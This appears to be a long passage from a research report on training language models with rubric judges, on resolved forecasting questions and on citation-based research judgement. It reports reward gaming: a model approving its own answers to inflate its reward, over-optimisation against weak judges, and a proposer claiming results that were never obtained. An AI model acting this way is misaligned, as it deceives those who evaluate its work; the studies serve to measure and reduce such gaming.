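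With the weaker judge, false credit rose from 39% to 65% of the model's apparent gains in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this judge peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the stronger judge, false credit in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

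The false credits fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's dose when the rubric also asked for its side effects. In the second, the judge assumed something the answer hadn't stated. In the third, the judge accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. Both of Mahmoud and colleagues' judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, though the cheap one made about seven times as many. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges even gave credit for required content that was missing altogether.

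A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a model was trained with a stronger judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar decline in medical answers to rubrics that add up points, which let a model make up for missing one critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. When the researchers grouped criteria that had to be met together, answers became more appropriate without covering less.

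The most extreme case comes from Dash and colleagues, who also let a model judge its own answers. Because the same weights produced the answers and the verdicts, the model could raise its reward by approving everything. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 updates while the reward it gave itself went up. The researchers then added examples with known verdicts and a penalty for approving answers that had failed, and the score rose to 77.0% after 100 updates.

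Over-optimisation therefore limits how much a given judge can improve a model, but early gains can be real. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), rubric training also raised scores from a judge that wasn't given the rubric, though only from 0.637 to 0.648, and that judge had a reference answer for comparison. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the judge's accuracy on the best answers matters most. This is a particular problem for literature, where a judge that can recognise a bad story but can't rank two good ones stops being useful once the model writes competently.

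### Whether practice at checkable work carries over

Developers could avoid much of this trouble if training a model on mathematics also made it better at conversation. Comparing finished models can't show whether it does, because models trained on mathematics and models trained on conversation differ in both their prompts and their rewards. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and rewards separately in *Where and What to Reward?*.

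The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-weight model with no training in conversation. Each run used 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), open-ended chat requests, or a mixture of these. The reward came either from a check against the known answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was not given a reference answer. Everything else stayed essentially the same, including the learning procedure and the 60 rounds of training.

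The researchers tested the models on MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For conversation, they used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. All scores are percentages, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
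|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

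The type of training hardly affected the mathematics and coding scores but greatly affected the conversation scores. Training on chat prompts with a reward model did almost as well on MATH500 as training on mathematics with a check, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Conversation scores were highest with both open-ended prompts and a reward model, and they stayed low with a check whatever the prompts. More training on checkable questions didn't help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Scores rose with more chat prompts, from 34.8 with 1,000 to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also meant more updates.

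Developers can improve one model at both mathematics and chat. A model trained first on mathematics with checked answers and then on chat with a reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either stage alone. The combination did have a drawback, as the model scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

Much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2 after mathematics training probably came from the model learning basic conversational skills, such as finishing an answer, rather than from more impressive transfer. Before training, a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and afterwards only 3% did. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Training on mathematics with a check raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with a reward model raised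 it to 35.1.

The gains in mathematics from chat training also need to be interpreted cautiously. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have picked up some sense of correct reasoning. But Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards, so the training may mostly bring out ability that a model already has. One result weighs slightly against this explanation. When allowed 32 tries at each of 90 competition problems, the chat-trained model solved 33 (36.7%) and the untrained model solved 30 (33.3%).

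All the models in the study had between three and eight billion weights. The pattern was the same in each, and the gap in conversation was about as wide at eight billion as at four billion, so nothing suggests that it closes with size. But one doubling can't show what happens in models more than a hundred times larger. The tests also covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so they don't show whether practice at short tasks prepares a model for long ones. Models judged all the replies. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but still put chat training well ahead, with 21.9 on AlpacaEval 2 against 8.9 for mathematics.

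In January 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2, a much larger model. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he blamed a decision to prioritize coding and reasoning. His account suggests that progress on checkable work did not automatically improve the prose, and that some of the weakness in AI writing comes from companies' priorities, which they can change, rather than from a missing training signal.

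### Learning style from an author's books

Developers may not need a judge if they have enough good writing for a model to imitate. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this in the experiment that measured readers' agreement. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

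The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe each excerpt's content, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left out the passages that the writers had to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

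The researchers report odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours the AI passage and one below 1 favours the human passage:

| How the AI produced the passage | Readers | Closeness to the author's style | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompt | Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| From a prompt | General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| After training on the author's books | Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
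| After training on the author's books | General readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

An odds ratio makes a preference look larger than it is. The 8.16 corresponds to trained writers choosing the AI passage 74% of the time. The odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human passage were 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. Their ratio is about 8. On quality, the 1.87 corresponds to only 58%, so the trained writers went from strongly preferring human passages to somewhat preferring AI passages.

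The amount of text available for an author made no clear difference. The median cost of training a copy and generating a novel's length of raw text was $81. Training also removed many of the clichés found in the prompted passages. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated, compared with 3% of those from the trained copies.

This result weakens one premise of the argument that such skills lack a training signal. A novel is the writer's actual work, so a model can learn from its thousands of decisions about rhythm and word choice, whereas most text about business only describes the work. GPT-4o learned a style that expert readers valued, even though no one scored its attempts. But demonstrations are not always enough. When Damani and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model on Reddit stories by imitation alone, its win rate fell and its stories got stuck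 in loops. GPT-4o was probably a much stronger model to begin with, and it had better prose to imitate, shorter passages to write and an outline to follow.

The trained copies wrote from an outline, which limits how far the result generalizes, because they did not have to decide what should happen or sustain a plot. They also wrote in a voice that someone else had invented. The human writers were imitating too, which they don't usually do, and they worked from 20 samples, while each copy had learned from all of its author's books.

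Evidence on longer texts is thinner. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from novels. After reading straight through, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which is too few to rule out chance. When they compared the translations piece by piece, they clearly preferred the human version, choosing it in 522 of 772 cases. The quality of the AI translation also varied much more within a single book than that of the human one. Writing an original novel would be a harder test for a model, because a translator starts with the plot and characters already in place.

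*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the author-imitation experiment, examines the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. A developer who builds a judge has to choose between these standards, and a model that satisfies one group may disappoint the other.

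Chakrabarty and Dhillon then told 21 of the writers which passages a machine had written. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some decided that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it. A judge that reads only the finished text could not reward a model for process or intention.

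## Forecasting world events, where the answer comes late

A forecast, unlike a judgement of a short story, can be checked against a clear result, but only weeks or years after the forecaster needed it. Tetlock found that many experienced experts were poor at forecasting, which people had long treated as a matter of experienced judgement. A few people, known as superforecasters, are much better. Research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Forecasting is therefore a skill that a model could learn, if it can learn from results that arrive so late.

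### Practising on questions that have already closed

Researchers avoid the wait by using the past. Suppose a website asked in March whether a central bank would cut interest rates by June. In September, a model that has seen nothing written after March can still attempt the question, and a program can score its forecast immediately. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Researchers collect questions with known outcomes, often from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability.
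2. For each question, they choose a cutoff date before the outcome was known and give the model only material published before then.
3. The model makes several attempts at the question, each ending in a probability.
4. A program scores each probability against the outcome, and the update makes the better attempts more likely, much as in RLVR.

The events must also have happened after the model's own training text ends, because otherwise it could simply remember the answers.

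### The Brier score

Most of these studies reward accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose that the event really does have a 70% chance. The table shows how different forecasts would score on average over many such events:

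| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast does best, and this holds for any probability. If the true chance is q and the forecast is f, the average score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Such a rule rewards honest probabilities even though nobody learns the true chance of a single event.

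A single result can still reward the wrong forecast. In the example, a forecast of 100% gets a perfect score seven times out of ten. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise and the shortage of similar events to learn from among the main difficulties of training forecasters.

The standard RLVR formula makes the problem worse because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and the model makes two attempts, forecasting 85% and 95%. Both are five points off, so they should earn the same reward on average. The 95% forecast scores 0.02 higher when the event happens and 0.18 lower when it doesn't. These differences cancel out on average, since 0.9 × 0.02 equals 0.1 × 0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so the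 frequent gains outweigh the rare losses and the model's forecasts drift towards certainty.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. After training with the standard formula, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for nonsense to keep the training stable.

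### How leaks spoil a backtest

A test on past events, or backtest, is reliable only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. Lee and colleagues write that in 2024 several groups reported language models forecasting nearly as well as superforecasters, and that later analyses found serious faults in such studies. Some used too few questions. Others asked about events that the models had already read about in training, or let web searches return articles written after the outcome.

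Even a small leak matters. If a model learns the answer to one question in twenty and scores close to zero on those, a true score of 0.200 becomes 0.190. Researchers often report leads of about 0.01 between models.

Some leaks come from the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects resolved questions, and some of them ask whether a company will release a product before 2030. Those will all have the answer "yes", because a "no" can't arrive until 2030. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used each training question only once, in date order, because after an update on a question, the model has already been pushed towards its answer.

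In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web during training, so they had to screen everything it found. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining result for hints of the outcome.

Strict screening can leave a model with very little information. In one example, a model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected pages that the model tried to open, so it relied on an article from 2024 and reasoned as if that year's election hadn't happened yet. It forecast a 20% chance, and because the meeting didn't take place, it earned an excellent score of 0.04. Lee and colleagues warn that models can earn rewards without reasoning properly more easily in forecasting than in most other reinforcement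 learning tasks.

### What training on outcomes has achieved

The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 program-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before each question's cutoff. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.215 to 0.190, with seven forecasts combined for each question. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. Training therefore closed less than half of the gap between the model and the market.

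In January 2026, much the same team published a follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). They trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, generated from news articles, about events days or weeks away. A separate model looked up the outcomes. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). A model from the same family with seven times as many weights, but without this training, scored 0.211. The gain is large, but Qwen3-32B had started out barely better than someone who always answers 50%.

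In April 2026, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models only on questions about future events. At eight each evening, the system issued 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Models searched the live web and made forecasts, and the following evening the system looked up the outcomes and updated the models' weights. The answers couldn't leak because they didn't exist when the models made their forecasts. Three small models became more accurate over eight days of training. The system discarded about 36% of the questions because their answers weren't available in time. The models could also consult prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to use the markets' forecasts.

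Two studies in October 2026 combined training on past questions with training in research. Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265. They report that it beat every leading model they tested, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better).

That lead is well within the noise. In the 2025 study, a lead of 0.011 on 1,265 questions was statistically significant and a lead of 0.010 was not. With 265 questions, the noise is √(1,265/265), or about 2.2, times as large, so a lead would need to be roughly 0.023 to be significant if the forecasts vary by a similar amount. Afifi and colleagues also point to a wider lead of 0.007 on the 104 questions where the crowd was least certain, but the threshold for that few questions is about 0.037. The result does support the claim that a small model can roughly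 match one that costs about 20 times as much per question.

Both models did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The crowd scored 0.189. The researchers chose questions whose market prices indicated an uncertain outcome, and they hid those prices from the models. When they revealed the prices, the leading models' scores improved by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any gain the researchers measured from training.

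Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, got more training examples from each event by having the model forecast it on several dates. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights, on 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 events. On 230 later events, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624 but still worse than the crowd's. Training on only one date per event reached 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. These scores aren't comparable with the others because they use a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors over all possible answers, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question.

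Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to find better evidence or to make better use of it. They took the articles found by the trained and untrained versions and gave each set to several models that couldn't search. Every model scored better with the trained version's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It still scored 0.035 better with no articles at all, so a good part of what it had learned was probably how confident to be in general.

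The results of Afifi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their largest and most reliable gains were in how often the model gave an answer and in calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is part of a forecaster's skill, but a model can improve it a good deal by making less confident forecasts, without understanding politics or economics any better.

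### Models against expert forecasters

The best AI forecasters are much stronger than these small trained models. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with people and keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues report that in the first results, from summer 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.122 and superforecasters had 0.096. By October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. A year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, a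 company that makes AI forecasters.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems compete. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

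A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, in which a team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros) faces a team of the ten best AI systems (the bots) on the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, gives the series so far:

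| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap nearly vanished between mid-2025 and early 2026. The teams may still be unequal, because the spring match had only 99 questions and its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The best individual forecasters may also still be human, since nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring and four did in the summer. Even so, Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027, and these results don't suggest that it will take longer.

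It isn't clear how much of this progress came from training on resolved questions. Hindustan Times attributes much of it to companies building larger general models. Lee and colleagues report that, in the early ForecastBench results, forecasting scores closely tracked both a model's general ability and the amount of computing used to train it. The developer of the bot that won the spring FutureEval tournament told Metaculus that the bot runs several searches in parallel and combines forecasts from general models. This looks like the kind of transfer that Patel doubted, but outsiders can't rule out that AI companies also train their general models on resolved questions.

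### How much the delay matters

These studies show that slow feedback doesn't rule out training on events up to a few months away. A delay postpones the first results but needn't reduce their number. If a system issued 500 questions a day and each took 90 days to resolve, it would get no answers for three months and then 500 a day. Using past questions avoids the initial wait because their answers are already known.

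This works because a forecast normally has no effect on the event. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same question, and one outcome is enough to score them all. Hindustan Times notes that developers can also wipe a system's memory and run it on the same question as often as they like, which isn't possible with a human forecaster. A manager's decisions, by contrast, affect the result, so past results can't be used to score a decision that nobody made.

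Slow feedback has made training harder and less productive than in mathematics, but hasn't prevented it. The outcomes are noisy, and the models trained on them have improved mostly in calibration. None of those tested against a market price they weren't shown has matched the crowd.

### Questions the method cannot reach

Practice on past events works only for short horizons, because the events have to come after the model's training text. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, and Ye and colleagues trained it on forecasts dated from August 2025 to February 2026, so it could practise forecasting only about seven months ahead. To practise twenty-year forecasts this way, a model would have to be trained without text from the past twenty years, which is most of the text that makes it capable. Lee and colleagues suggest using past events that a model recalls poorly, or inventing events that never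 happened. But an invented event has no real outcome, so somebody has to decide what the right answer would have been.

Tests have the same limit as training. The Metaculus Cup covers events only about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check. Very long-range forecasting may also leave little room for skill. Chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts random after about 15 days, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for wars or economies.

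Rare events provide very little signal even when they resolve quickly. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. A model that always forecasts 0% gets an average Brier score only 0.0001 worse than a model that correctly forecasts 1%. The formula used earlier for pricing policies, adapted to two forecasts of the same events, shows that we would need about 3,800 independent cases, about 38 of them disasters, to show reliably that a forecast of 1% was better than one of 0.1%.

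*Future-as-Label* used a different reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. This strengthens the training signal when a disaster happens, but disasters remain rare. Afifi and colleagues left out questions about such unlikely events by using only events that the market gave a 10% to 90% chance.

Some questions never get an answer. Official figures will show what inflation was a year after a tax cut, but not what it would have been without the cut. Forecasting outcomes well isn't enough to answer such questions. For example, towns call in flood engineers when the river is already rising, so a model might learn that towns which call them are more likely to flood. That would improve its flood forecasts, but a mayor couldn't use it to decide whether to call engineers, because it doesn't show whether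 they reduce the risk of flooding.

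## Research judgement, where success is measured by proxy

When a laboratory chooses one project over another, nobody learns what the rejected project would have produced. A mayor deciding whether to call in flood engineers also never sees the result of the other choice, but a flood is easy to measure. Scientists can't directly measure the value of a finding, even from a project they finish, so they rely on proxies such as citations, which take years to build up.

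Research judgement, often called research taste, is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and promising ways to tackle them, and to recognise when a line of work has failed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) distinguishes it from implementation, which is writing code, debugging it and running experiments. Researchers have many automatic tests of implementation and very few of judgement.

### Training on citations

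Citations are an imperfect signal, but there are a lot of them. Tong and colleagues used them to train one model to judge research and another to propose it:

1. They took 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same date, but one had significantly more citations.
2. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked a paper. It earned 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and its weights changed by GRPO. This model became the judge.
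3. A second model, the proposer, read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote several ideas for follow-up research.
4. The judge compared every idea with every other idea in the group, and each idea's reward was the share of these contests it won. With eight ideas there would be 28 contests, and an idea that beat five of its seven rivals would earn 5/7, or 0.71.
5. The proposer's weights changed by GRPO to make the winning ideas more likely.

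Ordinary RLVR can train the judge because citation counts provide an answer key. The proposer's rewards come from a learned judge, so the proposer can learn to raise its scores without improving.

The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the judge was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the scores for their best judge, which has 30 billion weights, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for the task.

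| Field | 30B model before training | 30B model after training | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.9 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Physics | 64.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| Other fields | 63.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Overall | 69.7 | 82.7 | 81.6 |

The trained judge's overall lead is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. A strong general model can therefore predict citations about as well as a smaller model trained to do it, so this skill doesn't depend on dedicated training. Such training might still help a strong model, but the comparison doesn't test this because nobody trained GPT-5.4 on the pairs. GPT-5.4 may also have had an unfair advantage, since it could have read later work that cited the test papers. The 30B judge's skill doesn't seem to depend on that kind of memory, since its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers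 from 2025, after its training data ended.

Dedicated training made much more difference in two comparisons with GPT-5, an older model. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted computer science papers into five levels by citations per year. The eight-billion-parameter model they trained picked the right level 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model of the same size to predict which of two methods would score higher on a benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. These tasks differ too much from Tong and colleagues' for a comparison of the results to show whether newer general models have closed the gap.

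### What citations leave out

Kale and colleagues point out that citations depend on a paper's quality, but also on its visibility, the habits of its field and social factors. They also object to Tong and colleagues' pairs, because the two papers in each pair usually have different goals, and a judge can do well by recognising the more fashionable topic. In one of Tong and colleagues' own examples, the judge correctly preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that data methods go out of date sooner.

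Fashion doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when Tong and colleagues tested pairs matched closely by topic and pairs linked to the same university researcher. The 30B judge also got better at predicting which of two papers had the higher peer-review scores (from 76.8% to 88.5%) and which had attracted more attention online (from 78.1% to 86.3%). But these are also measures of how people received a paper, so they can't show whether a judge would recognise an important finding that everyone ignored. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers get few citations at first.

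Citations also provide very little evidence of how well a scientist judges when to stop a project. A scientist who wisely abandons a project after a month publishes nothing from it, so it never enters the data.

Mule and colleagues' benchmark results are a more reliable signal than citations. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, each with the same goal and a measured winner. A model trained on these pairs could help a laboratory decide which of a hundred ideas to try first, but not whether the benchmark was worth improving on.

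### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues' 30B proposer won 81.5% of contests against its own untrained version. Three other language models decided each contest by majority vote, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. A proposer trained against a judge with no citation training won 73.0%. Since 50% would be a tie, only about a quarter of the improvement came from the citation data, and the rest from training against a judge at all.

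Approval from a panel of language models is weak evidence that an idea is good. Kale and colleagues trained a proposer in a similar way and asked three OpenAI models whether its ideas were impactful compared with those in real papers. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the ideas and GPT-5.1 approved only 19.9% of them, although both preferred the trained proposer to the untrained one. One of the winning ideas, for a system that detects faked faces, claimed state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks even though nobody had built the system.

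In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of gaming. They deducted points for invented results, recycled ideas and impractical plans. They also had another model reword each idea neutrally before the judge scored it, so that persuasive writing would not raise its score.

Gu and colleagues also trained judges on individual raters' preferences instead of citations. Two PhD researchers and three language models rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate judge on each set of ratings. The table shows how often three of these judges correctly predicted which of two ideas a given rater preferred. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

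| Whose preference | Judge trained on PhD researcher 1 | Judge trained on PhD researcher 2 | Judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.1% | 60.3% | 91.3% |

The two researchers shared a good deal of taste, as did the two language models, but a judge trained on Haiku's ratings could barely predict what either researcher liked. Two people are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason to distrust studies in which models both propose and rate the ideas. When the researchers compared ideas from their own trained proposers with those from GPT-4.1, they preferred their proposers' ideas in 36 of 60 cases, which is encouraging but could be luck.

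### Comparing proposals with what people published

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged language models' research proposals against the later choices of human researchers. They had the models search the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026.

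They measured resemblance in both citations and ideas. For citations, they divided the number of works that both documents cite by the number that at least one cites. If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 works and have 10 in common, the overlap is 10/50, or 20%. For ideas, they used a language model to split each document into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and to check which of these matched. Rarer matches counted for more.

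Even human papers don't resemble one another much. Zhong and colleagues call the score the 2026 papers get when compared with each other the human level, and on ideas it is only about 12%. The models reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, so their raw score on ideas was about 2%. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped.

The six models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon 375B. None was a frontier model. The Anthropic and Google models were small and cheap, and the only OpenAI model was the one that judged the matches. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best systems could propose.

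The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and motivation than on the approach or plan. For example, one human paper addressed how a model can adapt to a changing environment without losing its earlier skills. Its method added a small set of weights and updated only those. A proposal for the same problem kept all the weights fixed and had the model look up similar past cases.

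It isn't obvious that the human approach was better, and resemblance turned out to be a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas and got the lowest marks from expert reviewers. Zhong and colleagues had asked eleven reviewers to mark 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers out of 100, without telling them which were which:

| Documents | Presentation | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
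|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 62.5 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| All proposals | 58.2 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 38.5 |
| Proposals that matched a human paper | 58.7 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals that matched none | 57.6 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas, not opportunities that people had overlooked. The marks only partly support this. The human papers had an advantage, because researchers usually try an idea before they publish it and drop it if it fails, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the review was not really blind, and they could only guess whether an idea would succeed.

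*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) had eight models choose among possible next steps for existing research. The models often had a stable preference for directions other than those the papers' authors recommended. Their taste could be bad or merely different, and comparing their choices with the authors' doesn't show which.

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured how much help frontier models needed to arrive at the idea of a particular new paper. The model being tested generates multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which is given a summary of the paper, picks the right answer. Each hint is measured in bits, calculated as for the next token in text prediction, so an answer to which the first model assigned a 30% probability counts as −log₂ 0.3, or 1.74 bits.

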